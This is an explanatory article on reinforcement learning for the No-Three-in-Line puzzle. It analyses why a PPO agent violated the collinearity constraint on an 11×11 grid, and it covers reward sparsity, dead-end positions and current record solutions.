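# Constraint violations under sparse binary rewards: why policy-gradient training breaks hard geometric constraints, and whether reward shaping and exploration bonuses help

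## Rewards, policies and hard constraints

In reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning, a program called the agent learns by trial and error. The agent acts and receives a numerical reward, and a training algorithm adjusts it so that actions with good results become more likely. Policy-gradient methods are one family of these algorithms, and proximal policy optimization (PPO) is a common example.

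Many tasks have hard constraints, rules that make an otherwise good result fail if they are broken even once. For example, a school timetable that puts one teacher in two rooms at the same time is useless until it is fixed. Training by reward can handle such rules badly. In *Three Methods, One Problem*, Ramanathan, Joshi and colleagues (2025) trained a PPO agent that placed 20 points on a 10 × 10 grid with no three in line, but broke the rule on an 11 × 11 grid.

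### The No-Three-in-Line problem

The puzzle is more than a century old. Henry Dudeney, an English puzzle writer, asked how to place 16 pawns on a chessboard with no three on a straight line. In the general version, the board is an n × n grid, and D(n) is the largest number of points it can hold under the same rule. The rule applies to lines of every slope, including those that pass through few grid points.

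The upper limit is 2n points, because each of the n rows is a straight line and can hold at most two. An arrangement of 2n points therefore has exactly two in every row and, by the same argument, in every column. Prellberg (2026), in *Constraint Satisfaction Programming for the No-three-in-line Problem*, wrote this condition explicitly into a computer search.

Nobody knows whether every grid can reach the limit. As of October 28, 2026, the list of records in Universität Bielefeld's *The No-Three-in-Line Problem* had full solutions for every size from 2 to 74 and for 76 and 78. A long-standing conjecture holds that very large grids fall short, reaching only about 1.81 points per row. Arrangements of 22 points certainly exist for the 11 × 11 grid.

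Checking the rule takes only arithmetic. Call the three points A, B and C, with coordinates $(a_1,a_2)$, $(b_1,b_2)$ and $(c_1,c_2)$. They lie on one line exactly when

$$\det\begin{pmatrix} a_1 & a_2 & 1\\ b_1 & b_2 & 1\\ c_1 & c_2 & 1\end{pmatrix}=0, \quad\text{or equivalently}\quad (b_1-a_1)(c_2-a_2)=(c_1-a_1)(b_2-a_2).$$

For the points (1, 0), (3, 3) and (5, 6), the left side of the second equation is 2 × 6 = 12 and the right side is 4 × 3 = 12, so the points lie on a line. Moving the last point up one step to (5, 7) raises the left side to 14. The determinant is then 2, which is twice the area of the triangle the points form. An arrangement of 22 points contains 1,540 triples, and it is invalid if even one of them has a determinant of zero.

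### States, actions and returns

A 3 × 3 grid is large enough to show the vocabulary. The agent places points one at a time until there are six, the upper limit for n = 3. The *state* is the grid as it stands, with its filled and empty cells. An *action* is the choice of an empty cell. An *episode* is one complete run, from the empty grid to the sixth point. Here are two possible endings:

```
valid        invalid

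. ● ●        . ● ●
● . ●        ● ● .
● ● .        ● . ●
```

The right-hand grid respects all three rows, all three columns and one diagonal, and it breaks the rule on the other diagonal.

The *policy*, written $\pi_\theta(a\mid s)$, gives the probability of each action a in each state s. In modern work it is a neural network, and θ stands for the network's adjustable weights. The network computes a score for every action, and a function known as the softmax turns the scores into probabilities that add up to 1. The *return* is the sum of the rewards in an episode, with later rewards discounted:

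$$R=\sum_{t=0}^{T-1}\gamma^t r_t,$$

where $r_t$ is the reward at step t, T is the number of steps and γ is a discount factor between 0 and 1. With γ = 0.99, a reward of 1 for the sixth placement is worth 0.99⁵, about 0.95, at the start of the episode. The examples below set γ to 1 to keep the fractions simple.

Suppose the reward is 1 for a valid final grid and 0 for anything else, and the untrained policy picks among the empty cells at random. There are 84 ways to choose six cells out of nine. Universität Bielefeld's *Number of Solutions of the No_Three_in_Line Problem on Small Grids* lists two full solutions for n = 3: the grid on the left above and its mirror image. The success probability p is therefore 2/84, or 1/42. Since the return is 1 or 0, the expected return is also 1/42, which training must increase.

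### The policy gradient

Write τ for a whole episode, $P_\theta(\tau)$ for its probability under the current policy and $R(\tau)$ for its return. The quantity to maximise is the expected return,

$$J(\theta)=\sum_\tau P_\theta(\tau)\,R(\tau).$$

Its gradient, the direction in which a small change of the weights raises J fastest, looks impossible to compute, because the sum runs over every possible episode. A piece of calculus helps. The derivative of a logarithm gives $\nabla P = P\,\nabla\log P$, and substituting this turns the sum back into an average over episodes that the policy itself generates. The probability of an episode is a product of action probabilities and of the environment's own transition probabilities. Taking the logarithm turns the product into a sum, and the environment's terms drop out because they do not depend on θ. What remains is

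$$\nabla_\theta J=\mathbb{E}_{\tau\sim\pi_\theta}\Big[R(\tau)\sum_{t}\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(a_t\mid s_t)\Big].$$

REINFORCE, the simplest policy-gradient method, runs a batch of episodes, multiplies each one's return by the gradient of the log-probability of its actions, averages the results and moves the weights a small step in that direction. It requires only the episodes and their returns, not a description of the rule about lines.

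*A Closer Look at Invalid Action Masking in Policy Gradient Algorithms* (Huang and Ontañón, 2020) gives an example in which a policy has four actions with equal scores, so each has probability 0.25, and every action earns a reward of 1. If the agent picks action 0, the gradient for the four scores is (0.75, −0.25, −0.25, −0.25). The update raises the score of the chosen action and lowers the others, even though all four are equally good. These changes cancel out over many samples but not in a small batch, so the policy drifts away from equal probabilities.

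The algorithm can reduce that noise by subtracting a *baseline* from the return, a number that may depend on the state but not on the action. This leaves the average gradient unchanged, because the action probabilities always add up to 1 and their gradients therefore add up to 0. With a baseline of 1 in the four-action example, every update equals the true gradient, which is zero.

The usual baseline is the *value* of the state, V(s), the expected return from s onwards under the current policy. Let Q(s, a) be the expected return after taking action a in state s. Agarwal, Kakade and colleagues (2019), in *On the Theory of Policy Gradient Methods*, define the *advantage* as the difference,

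$$A(s,a)=Q(s,a)-V(s),$$

which measures how much better an action is than the policy's average behaviour in that state. On the empty 3 × 3 grid, under the random policy, V is 1/42. Both solutions leave the centre empty, so a first point in the centre has Q = 0 and an advantage of −1/42. No rule is broken at that moment, yet the episode cannot end in success: the grid is already at a dead end. A corner belongs to one of the two solutions, which gives Q = 1/56, slightly below average. The middle cell of a side belongs to both, with Q = 1/28 and an advantage of +1/84. An exact policy gradient would therefore shift the first move towards the sides.

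The agent isn't given these fractions, so a *critic*, which is either a second network or a second output of the policy network, learns to estimate V from past episodes. The algorithm can then use $r_t+\gamma V(s_{t+1})-V(s_t)$ to judge a move before the episode ends. If a placement leads into a dead end and the critic has learned to give dead ends a low value, the estimate drops immediately and the algorithm attributes the failure to that placement. The critic has little data for learning these estimates when almost no past episodes have succeeded.

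### PPO's clipped objective

REINFORCE uses each batch of episodes for one update and then throws it away. Reusing the batch is tempting, but Schulman, Wolski and colleagues (2017), in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms*, reported that repeated steps on the same data often change the policy destructively. PPO, which they introduced in that paper, takes several passes over a batch and removes the incentive to move far from the policy that collected it. Its central formula is

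$$L^{\text{CLIP}}(\theta)=\hat{\mathbb{E}}_t\Big[\min\big(\rho_t(\theta)\hat A_t,\ \operatorname{clip}(\rho_t(\theta),\,1-\epsilon,\,1+\epsilon)\,\hat A_t\big)\Big].$$

The symbols have these meanings:

- $\hat{\mathbb{E}}_t$ is the average over all the steps in the batch.
- $\hat A_t$ is the estimated advantage of the action at step t.
- $\theta_{\text{old}}$ stands for the weights that collected the batch, and θ for the weights under adjustment.
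- $\rho_t(\theta)$ is the probability of the action now, $\pi_\theta(a_t\mid s_t)$, divided by its probability when the agent took it, $\pi_{\theta_{\text{old}}}(a_t\mid s_t)$.
- ε sets the width of the permitted band, and a typical value is 0.2.
- clip replaces any ratio outside the band from 1 − ε to 1 + ε with the nearest edge of the band.

Suppose an action had probability 0.10 and turned out well. Raising its probability improves the objective up to 0.12, and raising it further gains nothing. If the action turned out badly, lowering its probability improves the objective only down to 0.08. The minimum in the formula matters when an update has gone the wrong way, for instance by making a good action less likely, because it removes the clipping and leaves the full correction in place.

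Schulman and colleagues tested the clipped version with ε = 0.2 on seven simulated robot tasks, scaling scores so that a random policy gets 0 and the best result gets 1. It averaged 0.82, while the same method without clipping averaged −0.39, which is worse than a random policy.

The complete objective has two more terms:

$$L^{\text{CLIP}}(\theta)-c_1\,(V_\theta(s_t)-V_t^{\text{targ}})^2+c_2\,S[\pi_\theta](s_t).$$

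The squared difference trains the critic to predict the target value $V_t^{\text{targ}}$, which comes from the observed returns. S is the *entropy* of the policy, $-\sum_a\pi_\theta(a\mid s)\log\pi_\theta(a\mid s)$. It is largest when all actions are equally likely and 0 when one action is certain, so adding it as an *entropy bonus* makes the policy become deterministic more slowly. The constants $c_1$ and $c_2$ weight the two terms.

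### Hard or soft, sparse or dense, binary or graded

Discussions of tasks like this one often confuse three distinctions. The first is whether a constraint is *hard or soft*, which is part of the task itself. A soft constraint can be violated in exchange for a penalty. For example, a late delivery costs money, but it may be worth being late if the detour saves enough. A hard constraint can't be violated, whatever the gain. A problem with a hard constraint is written "maximise f subject to g ≤ 0", and one with a soft constraint is written "maximise f − βg", where g measures the violation and β is the penalty per unit of violation.

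The same choice comes up inside the training algorithms. Trust region policy optimization, PPO's predecessor, sets a firm limit on how far one update may move the policy. Its theory suggested a penalty instead, but Schulman and colleagues explain that no single penalty coefficient β works well across different problems, or even throughout training on one problem.

*Sparse or dense* describes when rewards arrive. Agarwal and colleagues call a reward sparse if the agent receives it only in a small set of states. A dense reward gives feedback at most steps. *Binary or graded* describes how finely a reward distinguishes between results. For example, a single mark out of 100 at the end of a course is sparse and graded.

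Four possible reward rules for the 3 × 3 grid show how these properties combine. The last two columns give the undiscounted return for the valid and the invalid grid drawn earlier.

| Reward rule | Timing | Values | Valid grid | Invalid grid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 at the end for a valid grid, otherwise 0 | sparse | binary | 1 | 0 |
| At the end, the share of the eight lines without three points | sparse | graded | 1 | 0.875 |
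| 1 for each placement that completes no line, otherwise 0 | dense | binary | 6 | 5 |
| After each placement, the share of the eight lines without three points | dense | graded | 6 | 5.5 to 5.875, depending on the order |

The constraint is equally hard in all four rows. The invalid grid has no value as an answer to the puzzle, even with a return of 5.875 out of 6. The rows differ in the information that reaches the training algorithm and in how much the agent loses by breaking the rule. The third row can be misread, because each reward is binary but the six rewards add up to a graded return.

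Real training set-ups also mix these properties. Ramanathan and colleagues used a dense reward that gave their agent +1 for each valid placement and −10 for each one that put three points in line, but they counted an episode as a success only if it ended with 2n points and no violation. Similarly, a laboratory robot could receive a dense reward for every centimetre it moves a flask towards the shelf, even though dropping the flask would ruin the sample.

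Mathematicians who work on the puzzle also use a graded score, the *defect*. For an n × n grid, it is 2n minus the largest number of points that anyone can place without three in line, usually within one class of symmetrical arrangements. A defect of 2 is closer to a solution than a defect of 6, but only a defect of 0 is a solution, as Universität Bielefeld notes beside its table of defects.

### Exploration

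*Exploration* means trying actions with uncertain results, at the risk of a lower return now, to find something better. REINFORCE and PPO have no separate mechanism for it. OpenAI's documentation page *Proximal Policy Optimization* explains that PPO explores by sampling actions from its latest policy. According to the page, the policy usually becomes less random as training proceeds and can get stuck in a local optimum, where no small change improves the policy although better ones exist.

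This follows from the policy-gradient formula, which averages over episodes drawn from $\pi_\theta$. An arrangement that never appears in the sample adds no term to the estimate, however good it is. On the 3 × 3 grid, a random policy averages one success in 42 episodes, but there is a 36% chance that a batch of 42 contains none. With a reward only for full success and no baseline, the estimated reward gradient for that batch is exactly zero, so it leaves the weights unchanged. Agarwal and colleagues point out more generally that a policy which never visits a rewarding state has a zero gradient, no matter how far it is from the best policy. The entropy bonus still keeps the agent's choices varied in such a batch, but it contains no information about which cells belong to a solution.

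## The No-Three-in-Line experiment

The agent that Ramanathan and colleagues trained never had to learn from such an empty batch, because every point it placed earned a reward or a penalty. It still failed on the 11 × 11 grid. When discussing remedies, they wrote of the need to handle "sparse binary rewards", but that phrase does not describe the reward they used. The mismatch affects which remedies are likely to help.

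### Set-up

The agent places points one at a time, as in the 3 × 3 example, with 121 cells to choose from on the 11 × 11 grid. An action mask, a filter that gives forbidden actions zero probability, rules out the occupied cells and nothing else. An empty cell in line with two existing points stays open to the agent, which has to learn from penalties to avoid it. After each placement the program checks the new point against every pair of earlier ones. (The same check, run before the placement, would have found every forbidden cell.)

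An episode ends when 2n points are on the grid. The reward has five cases:

| Event | Reward |
|---|---|
| The new point puts no three in line | +1 |
| The new point puts three in line | −10 |
| The agent tries an occupied cell | −1 |
| 2n points are on the grid, with no violation | +100 |
| 2n points are on the grid, with at least one violation | +10 |

The −1 never comes into play, since the mask already removes the occupied cells.

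The policy and the critic share a network with two hidden layers of 512 units each, which has about 388,000 weights for the 11 × 11 grid. The network receives the cells as a flat list, so its structure doesn't encode which cells are neighbours or which lie on a common line, and it has to learn every line from experience. The number of inputs and outputs depends on the grid size, so training starts from scratch at each size.

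Training ran for 10 million steps, with 30 copies of the environment in parallel. Each batch held 61,440 steps, or about 2,800 episodes on the 11 × 11 grid, for a total of roughly 455,000 episodes. The discount factor was 0.99, PPO's clipping range was 0.2, and the entropy bonus had a weight of 0.01. After every million steps, Ramanathan and colleagues ran 20 evaluation episodes. They kept the version of the agent with the best composite score, which combined points placed, efficiency and constraint satisfaction. Everything ran on an Apple M2 with 32 GB of memory.

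### Results by grid size

PPO found full solutions on the 5 × 5, 8 × 8 and 10 × 10 grids. On the 11 × 11 grid it placed all 22 points, but three of them were in line.

Ramanathan and colleagues also tried integer programming and PatternBoost on the same puzzle. For integer programming, they used Gurobi, a commercial solver, which searches for the largest arrangement that satisfies one inequality for each line. In PatternBoost, a neural network learns from the best arrangements found so far and proposes new ones. The table shows how many points each method placed, with a dash for sizes where they gave no result.

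| Grid | Upper limit | Integer programming | PatternBoost | PPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 × 5 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| 8 × 8 | 16 | 16 | 16 | 16 |
| 10 × 10 | 20 | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| 11 × 11 | 22 | – | – | 22, with one violation |
| 12 × 12 | 24 | 24 | 24 | – |
| 14 × 14 | 28 | 28 | 28 | – |
| 15 × 15 | 30 | 30 | 29 | – |
| 19 × 19 | 38 | 38 | – | – |

In 2026 the team prepared a new version for ICML, a machine-learning conference. In *Four Methods, One Problem*, Ramanathan, Prellberg and colleagues reported the same limits for these three methods and added a fourth, energy minimisation, which found full solutions on some grids up to 18 × 18.

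The methods in the table had different access to the rule, so the table is not a fair ranking of learning methods. The integer program includes an inequality for every line, so any solution it returns is valid. PatternBoost completes its proposals with a greedy procedure that fills only permitted cells. PPO had to infer the rule from penalties, and its mask allowed moves that put three points in line.

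The scoring also put the PPO agent at a disadvantage. Ramanathan and colleagues called PatternBoost's 29 points out of 30 on the 15 × 15 grid "graceful degradation rather than catastrophic failure", in contrast to PPO. Yet if a 22-point configuration contains a single collinear triple, deleting one of those three points leaves 21 with no three in line, which is also one short of the limit. The agent could not have submitted those 21 points because it could neither stop early nor remove a point.

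### What an episode earns

The reward cases overlap because the last point of a perfect grid is a valid placement, worth +1, and also completes the grid, worth +100. Ramanathan and colleagues do not state in their written definition whether the two rewards are added together, but they list a code repository for each method.

If the cases do add up, a perfect episode on the 11 × 11 grid earns 22 for its placements and 100 for completion, a total of 122. An episode with one violation earns 21 for the valid placements, loses 10 and gains 10 for completion, which leaves 21. In general, with v placements that put three in line,

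$$R(v)=\begin{cases}122 & \text{if } v=0,\\ (22-v)-10v+10=32-11v & \text{if } v\ge 1.\end{cases}$$

If the completion reward instead replaces the ordinary reward for the last point, a perfect episode earns 121. An episode with one violation earns 20 if the violation comes before the last placement, and 31 if it comes on the last placement, because the +10 then replaces the −10. A program that applied only the first matching case from the top of the list would never give the 100, which can't be the intent. The rest of this section adds the rewards from all matching cases.

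With a discount factor of γ = 0.99, a perfect episode is still worth far more from the start (about 101) than an episode with one violation (between 17 and 19, depending on when the violation happens).

So the first violation costs 101 and each further one costs 11. This has an odd consequence for an agent that cannot yet succeed reliably. Compare two policies. One ends every episode with exactly one violation and averages 21. The other reaches a perfect grid in 9% of its episodes and commits two violations in the rest, for an average of 0.09 × 122 + 0.91 × 10, or about 20.1. Training on expected return favours the policy that never solves the puzzle. Anyone who simply wants a valid arrangement would choose the other one, which is almost certain to produce one within 100 episodes. (The success rate has to reach about 10% before its average return overtakes 21.)

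Nobody has shown that this happened in the experiment. But the final agent was chosen by composite score, which could have the same bias towards reliable near misses because it rewards placing points and keeping violation counts low.

### Was the reward sparse?

The agent received this reward 22 times per episode, and the return varied with the number of violations, so the reward was neither sparse nor binary. Ramanathan and colleagues described the design as "sparse rewards and dense penalties", although the +1 for a valid placement is not sparse either. Only the completion bonus resembles the reward in their diagnosis, because it arrives once, at the end, and takes one of two values.

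*Geometry-Aware MCTS for Extremal Problems in Combinatorial Geometry* (Zhang, Zhuang and colleagues, 2026) nevertheless repeats this diagnosis. It cites the PPO result and attributes it to a sparse-reward "validity cliff", meaning that one bad placement makes the whole grid worthless. The returns above do drop sharply, from 122 for a perfect episode to 21. If no training episode ended perfectly, the agent never received the higher return, and a lack of exploration would be a fair description of the problem. Even then, the agent had plenty to learn from, because every violation, including the last remaining one, brings the same −10 penalty at the placement that completes the line.

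That timing points to a different problem, because the agent may have had no good move left by the time the penalty arrives. A set of points can respect the rule and still block every remaining cell, and on large grids this can happen early. MathWorld's *No-Three-in-a-Line Problem* lists the smallest such sets, and on the 11 × 11 grid ten points are enough. An agent that reached one of these arrangements would collect +1 for each of the ten points. It would then have to place twelve more, each in line with two others, and finish with a return of −100. The penalties are frequent, but they fall on the last twelve placements, so the critic has to learn to trace them back to whichever of the ten rewarded placements caused the dead end.

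It is unclear whether the agent still had a permitted cell available when it broke the rule on the 11 × 11 grid. If it did, masking every line-completing cell would have prevented the violation. If it did not, the mask would have left the agent stuck at 21 points or fewer, and the error to correct came earlier. Ramanathan and colleagues reported that the violation fell in a crowded region where many lines cross, which is consistent with both possibilities. They suggested that the network fails to track the constraint across the whole grid beyond about 20 points. The evidence for that threshold is a success with 20 points and a failure with 22.

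Two design choices made dead ends worse. First, the agent must place 2n points, so when it reaches a dead end with a valid arrangement of 20 or 21, it has to add points that violate the constraint. Second, episodes continue after a violation, as Ramanathan and colleagues put it, "to allow recovery from mistakes". But placed points stay where they are, so after forming a line of three the agent can no longer earn the bonus of 100 in that episode and can only limit further violations. If the first violation comes at the eighth placement, the remaining 14 of the 22 steps come from an episode that has already failed.

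Letting episodes continue after a violation may still help. A weak policy breaks the rule early, so if every violation ended the episode, the agent would seldom see a crowded grid and would get little practice at finding the permitted cells in one. Ramanathan and colleagues did not compare the two choices, so it is unknown how much the wasted steps hurt training or how much the practice helps.

### The untested remedies

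Ramanathan and colleagues suggested "more sophisticated shaping, intrinsic motivation signals, or exploration bonuses". Shaping adds intermediate rewards to guide learning, while intrinsic motivation and exploration bonuses reward the agent for encountering something new. They also proposed supervised pretraining before reinforcement learning, and training on small grids before large ones. They tested none of these. The 2026 version added energy minimisation, which replaces the step-by-step agent, to the comparison. Its PPO result is unchanged.

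A record of the training episodes could have narrowed the choice, but Ramanathan and colleagues reported neither the number of perfect episodes nor how violations changed during training. If none of the 455,000 episodes on the 11 × 11 grid was perfect, the agent never received the bonus, and help with exploration would be worth trying. If hundreds were perfect and the final policy still failed, the agent found perfect solutions without learning to repeat them, and the network size, the critic or the learning rate would be a more likely cause than exploration.

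The critic may be partly at fault in any case. If it has learned to predict a return of about 20 and the actual return is about 100, the squared error is in the thousands, while an unexpected +1 produces an error of 1. Because the critic and policy share hidden layers, correcting such a large error can also disrupt the policy. Scaling down the rewards is a common precaution, but they did not mention doing so.

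### What one failing grid can show

The result shows that this agent, with this reward and this amount of training, solved a puzzle with 20 points but not one with 22. It also shows that a penalty ten times the ordinary reward, applied at the moment of violation, was not enough to enforce the rule.

Ramanathan and colleagues wrote that reinforcement learning consistently produced violations beyond n = 10 and that this reveals a fundamental difficulty, but 11 × 11 was the only larger grid on which they tested PPO. They reported no repeated training runs from different random starting points. They acknowledged that limited computing power kept them from tuning exhaustively or trying other network designs.

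The team's later work shows that results from a single grid size can be misleading. In the 2026 version, energy minimisation succeeded in none of ten runs on the 17 × 17 grid and in nine of ten on the 18 × 18 grid. If the team had stopped at the first size where it failed, as they did with PPO, they would have concluded that it could not solve the 18 × 18 grid.

The 11 × 11 grid also has many more constraints than the 10 × 10 grid. The integer program needs one inequality for each line that passes through at least three cells. Ramanathan and colleagues counted 5,524 such lines for the 19 × 19 grid, and the same count gives 406 for the 10 × 10 grid and 628 for the 11 × 11 grid, an increase of 55%. The agent had to learn the additional lines with the same hidden layers and in fewer episodes, since 10 million steps make 500,000 episodes of 20 placements but only about 455,000 of 22.

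Twenty evaluation episodes is a small sample. A policy with a one-in-eight chance of solving the puzzle on each attempt would be a good way to find solutions, yet it would have a 7% chance of failing all 20 times. The evidence may be even weaker than the sample size suggests. If the agent always took its most probable action during evaluation, it would fill the empty grid the same way every time, and 20 episodes would provide no more evidence than one. Ramanathan and colleagues do not specify whether it did.

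They also wrote that performance fell by 42% at n = 11, without defining the measure. It can't be the number of points, because deleting one to remove the single violation only lowers the count from 22 to 21. A drop in success rate from 95% to 55% would be a 42% relative decrease, but an agent that succeeded more than half the time would hardly count as a failure. The composite score is the most likely candidate, but they give no formula for it, so the figure is best left out of any comparison.

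### The current records

Full solutions exist for grids much larger than those in the experiment. When Ramanathan and colleagues published their results in December 2025, searchers had found solutions with 2n points for every grid up to 58 × 58. Prellberg, who also co-authored the PPO experiment, extended this range to 60 × 60 with a constraint solver, a program that searches under explicitly stated rules.

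Prellberg also holds the current record, 156 points on the 78 × 78 grid. *16 пешек и 120 лет без ответа* (Antipov, 2026), a Russian news report of November 19, still listed 75 and 77 as the only smaller sizes without a known full solution.

Most of the recent records came from programs that handle the rule explicitly. According to the log at Universität Bielefeld, Marijn Heule of Carnegie Mellon University found the first solutions for eight sizes (65, 67, 69 to 73, and 76) between June and August 2026. Heule used a SAT solver, which searches for a way to satisfy a list of yes-or-no conditions. People have also found solutions using general-purpose language models, though not for the largest sizes. In July, Jacob Davies used ChatGPT 5.6 Sol to construct 619 new solutions for grid sizes between 21 and 57. In August, Aleksei Kudriashov found nine more with Claude's help.

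Symmetry is probably part of the reason 75 and 77 are missing while 76 and 78 are not. Many record searches consider only arrangements that look the same after a quarter turn. Except for a point in the central cell of an odd grid, the points of such an arrangement come in groups of four, so choosing 39 points at n = 78 determines all 156. On an odd grid, 2n is two more than a multiple of four, and the central cell can hold only one of the two extra points, so no full solution has this symmetry. MathWorld lists the largest odd solutions under a weaker symmetry, in which the quarter turn does not have to preserve the points on the long diagonals.

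In February, according to Antipov, Prellberg estimated that the first serious obstacles to full solutions might appear around n = 493, but warned that the estimate was very rough. In July six mathematicians proved that sufficiently large grids can always reach the corresponding upper limit if the rule allows three or more points on a line. Their proof does not cover the original rule, which allows two. For that rule, *Moment obstructions and continuum-to-discrete bounds for checkerboard no-three-in-line sets* (2026) still gives about 1.5 points per row as the best guarantee from any known construction on very large grids.

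## Why an all-or-nothing reward teaches less as the problem grows

The 11 × 11 grid has 1,120 full solutions, almost as many as the 1,135 for the 10 × 10 grid, according to OEIS's *No-3-in-line problem on n X n grid*, an entry in an online encyclopedia of number sequences. If rotations and reflections of an arrangement count only once, the larger grid has slightly more, with 158 against 156 in OEIS's *No-3-in-line problem*. But the number of arrangements that fail grows quickly.

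### The odds of a valid arrangement

Suppose an agent already knows that every row must hold exactly two points, but places them at random within the row. Each row offers n(n − 1)/2 pairs of cells, so the number of possible arrangements is

$$\left(\frac{n(n-1)}{2}\right)^{n}.$$

This is 45¹⁰ on the 10 × 10 grid and 55¹¹ on the 11 × 11 grid, which is about 410 times as many.

| Grid | Arrangements with two points per row | Full solutions | One solution in |
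|---|---|---|---|
| 5 × 5 | 100,000 | 32 | 3,125 |
| 8 × 8 | 3.8 × 10¹¹ | 380 | 1.0 × 10⁹ |
| 10 × 10 | 3.4 × 10¹⁶ | 1,135 | 3.0 × 10¹³ |
| 11 × 11 | 1.4 × 10¹⁹ | 1,120 | 1.2 × 10¹⁶ |
| 18 × 18 | 2.1 × 10³⁹ | 152,210 | 1.4 × 10³⁴ |

An untrained agent that picks empty cells at random, without regard to rows, has about a 1 in 5 × 10¹⁷ chance of a full solution on the 10 × 10 grid and about a 1 in 7 × 10²⁰ chance on the 11 × 11 grid. It would have to repeat the 10 × 10 training run of 500,000 episodes about a trillion times for one expected success.

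The PPO agent still solved the 10 × 10 grid, so its dense reward must have led it to a policy with a far higher success probability than random placement. The table also makes rarity look like a poor explanation for a failure at exactly 11 × 11. The odds worsen by a factor of about 30,000 from 8 × 8 to 10 × 10, but by a factor of only 415 from 10 × 10 to 11 × 11. Learning depends on the success probability p under the agent's current policy, which the counts alone do not determine.

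### Dead ends

The ten-point arrangements that block the whole 11 × 11 grid are obvious dead ends. Most dead ends are harder to recognize because they still have free cells, and the solution counts show how early they appear.

On the 11 × 11 grid, at least 80% of the five-point arrangements with no three points in a line cannot be extended to a full solution. The grid has 1,120 solutions, each containing 26,334 groups of five points, so at most 29.5 million five-point arrangements can be extended to a solution. There are 198.8 million ways to choose five cells. The grid has 6,992 triples of cells in a line, and each triple belongs to 6,903 groups of five, so at most 48.3 million groups contain three points in a line. That leaves at least 150.5 million groups that don't, of which at most 29.5 million can be extended. For six points, the share that cannot be extended is at least 95%. On the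 10 × 10 grid, the same calculation gives at least 67% for five points and 91% for six.

An agent that places its first six points at random on the 11 × 11 grid without breaking the rule can almost certainly no longer succeed, with 16 points still to place. A trained agent does not choose at random, but it has to learn which harmless-looking openings to avoid.

Looking one move ahead is not enough to avoid dead ends. To make training examples for PatternBoost, Ramanathan and colleagues used a greedy procedure that places each point in the permitted cell that leaves the most cells available afterwards. It never breaks the rule, and it stops when nothing more fits. They wrote that PatternBoost matched the upper limit on grids up to 14 × 14 even though none of its examples was a full solution. If so, all 20,000 greedy arrangements for the 14 × 14 grid were dead ends. PatternBoost's 29-point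 arrangement on the 15 × 15 grid was also a dead end, because the method adds points until no permitted cell remains before it scores an arrangement, so there was no room for a thirtieth.

An all-or-nothing reward gives a return of 0 for all of these, whether the fatal placement was the third or the twentieth, and whether the agent got stuck at 12 points or at 29.

### Compounding errors

A longer episode also gives the agent more chances to make a mistake. In the simplest model, each placement is safe with the same probability q, independently of the others, and an episode of k placements succeeds with probability

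$$p=q^{k}.$$

With q = 0.97, p is about 0.54 for 20 placements and 0.51 for 22. Two extra points cost three percentage points.

Ramanathan and colleagues described a much sharper change, from consistently solving the 10 × 10 grid to "systematic failure" on the 11 × 11 grid. They published no success rates, but if the rate had fallen from 95% to 5%, the chance of an error per placement in this model would have had to rise from 0.26% to 12.7%, an almost fiftyfold increase. Compounding alone can't explain such a large drop in success, so q must also have been much lower on the larger grid.

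It could be, for two reasons. First, errors are not independent, because an agent in a dead end will certainly break the rule later, however careful it is. Second, q depends on training, which started from scratch at each grid size, so a small difference in difficulty could have decided whether the agent began to learn at all.

### What a 0/1 reward does to the gradient

Take the pure case, with a return of 1 for full success and 0 for anything else. The expected return is then simply p. In the policy-gradient formula, every failed episode contributes zero, and only the successful ones remain:

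$$\nabla_\theta\, p=\mathbb{E}\Big[R(\tau)\sum_t\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(a_t\mid s_t)\Big]=p\cdot\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(a_t\mid s_t)\;\Big|\;\text{success}\Big].$$

The average over successful episodes sets the gradient's direction, and p scales the result. If each term $\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta$ has length at most κ and the episode has T steps, the gradient has length at most pTκ.

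The 3 × 3 grid shows both parts. For the first move, the gradient with respect to a cell's score is

$$p\times\big(\text{share of successful episodes that start with the cell}-\text{its current probability}\big).$$

A random policy starts with each cell 1/9 of the time. Among its successful episodes, 1/6 start with each side's middle cell, 1/12 with each corner and none with the centre. Subtracting 1/9 from these shares gives brackets of 1/18, −1/36 and −1/9. With p = 1/42, the gradients are 1/756, −1/1512 and −1/378. If p were a million times smaller and the brackets stayed the same, all three gradients would be a million times smaller.

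A small gradient is a problem mainly because the algorithm has to estimate it from sampled episodes. If the gradient could be computed exactly, the algorithm could make up for its size by taking larger steps. Adam, the optimiser in the experiment, does roughly this by dividing each update by the recent size of the gradient. But rescaling doesn't help if none of the sampled episodes succeeds.

The 11 × 11 experiment had a budget of 455,000 episodes, spread over 163 updates of about 2,800 episodes each. The table shows what an all-or-nothing reward would have delivered with that budget if p had stayed fixed.

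| Success probability p | Expected successes per update | Expected successes in the whole run | Chance of none in the whole run |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 2.8 | 455 | practically 0 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.28 | 45 | practically 0 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 0.028 | 4.5 | 1% |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.0028 | 0.45 | 63% |

At a success rate of 1 in 100,000, the agent would probably have succeeded a few times, but more than 95% of its updates would have contained no successes. Late successes would also have had less effect than early ones, because the learning rate fell by a fifth after every million steps and was 13% of its starting value in the last million.

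### Why the failure can be sudden

A low p also slows the growth of p. A small step of size η along the gradient raises p by about η times the squared length of the gradient, and the gradient is itself proportional to p. If the average over successful episodes keeps roughly the same length, p grows according to

$$\frac{dp}{dt}=c\,p^{2},\qquad\text{so}\qquad \frac{1}{p(t)}=\frac{1}{p(0)}-ct,$$

where t is training time and c is a constant. Suppose the training budget is such that ct reaches 1,000 by the end. A policy that starts at p = 1/900 takes off before the budget runs out. One that starts at 1/1,100 ends at 1/100, and one that starts at 1/10,000 ends at 1/9,000, hardly better than before.

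This idealisation assumes exact gradients and plain gradient ascent, and it breaks down as p approaches 1. But unlike the compounding model, it produces a sharp threshold, where a modest difference in starting success rate determines whether training reaches reliable success or makes almost no progress.

How much of this applies to the real agent, whose reward was mostly dense? If its reward cases add up, as assumed earlier, an episode with v violations earns 32 − 11v, plus another 90 if v = 0. The expected return is therefore

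$$J=32-11\,\mathbb{E}[v]+90\,p.$$

The 𝔼[v] term has a useful gradient even when p is tiny, so the agent can always learn to break the rule less often. The last term is a small all-or-nothing reward, and at p = 10⁻⁶ it adds less than 0.0001 to the expected return. Until perfect grids become fairly common, training mainly lowers the average number of violations.

### What the theorems cover

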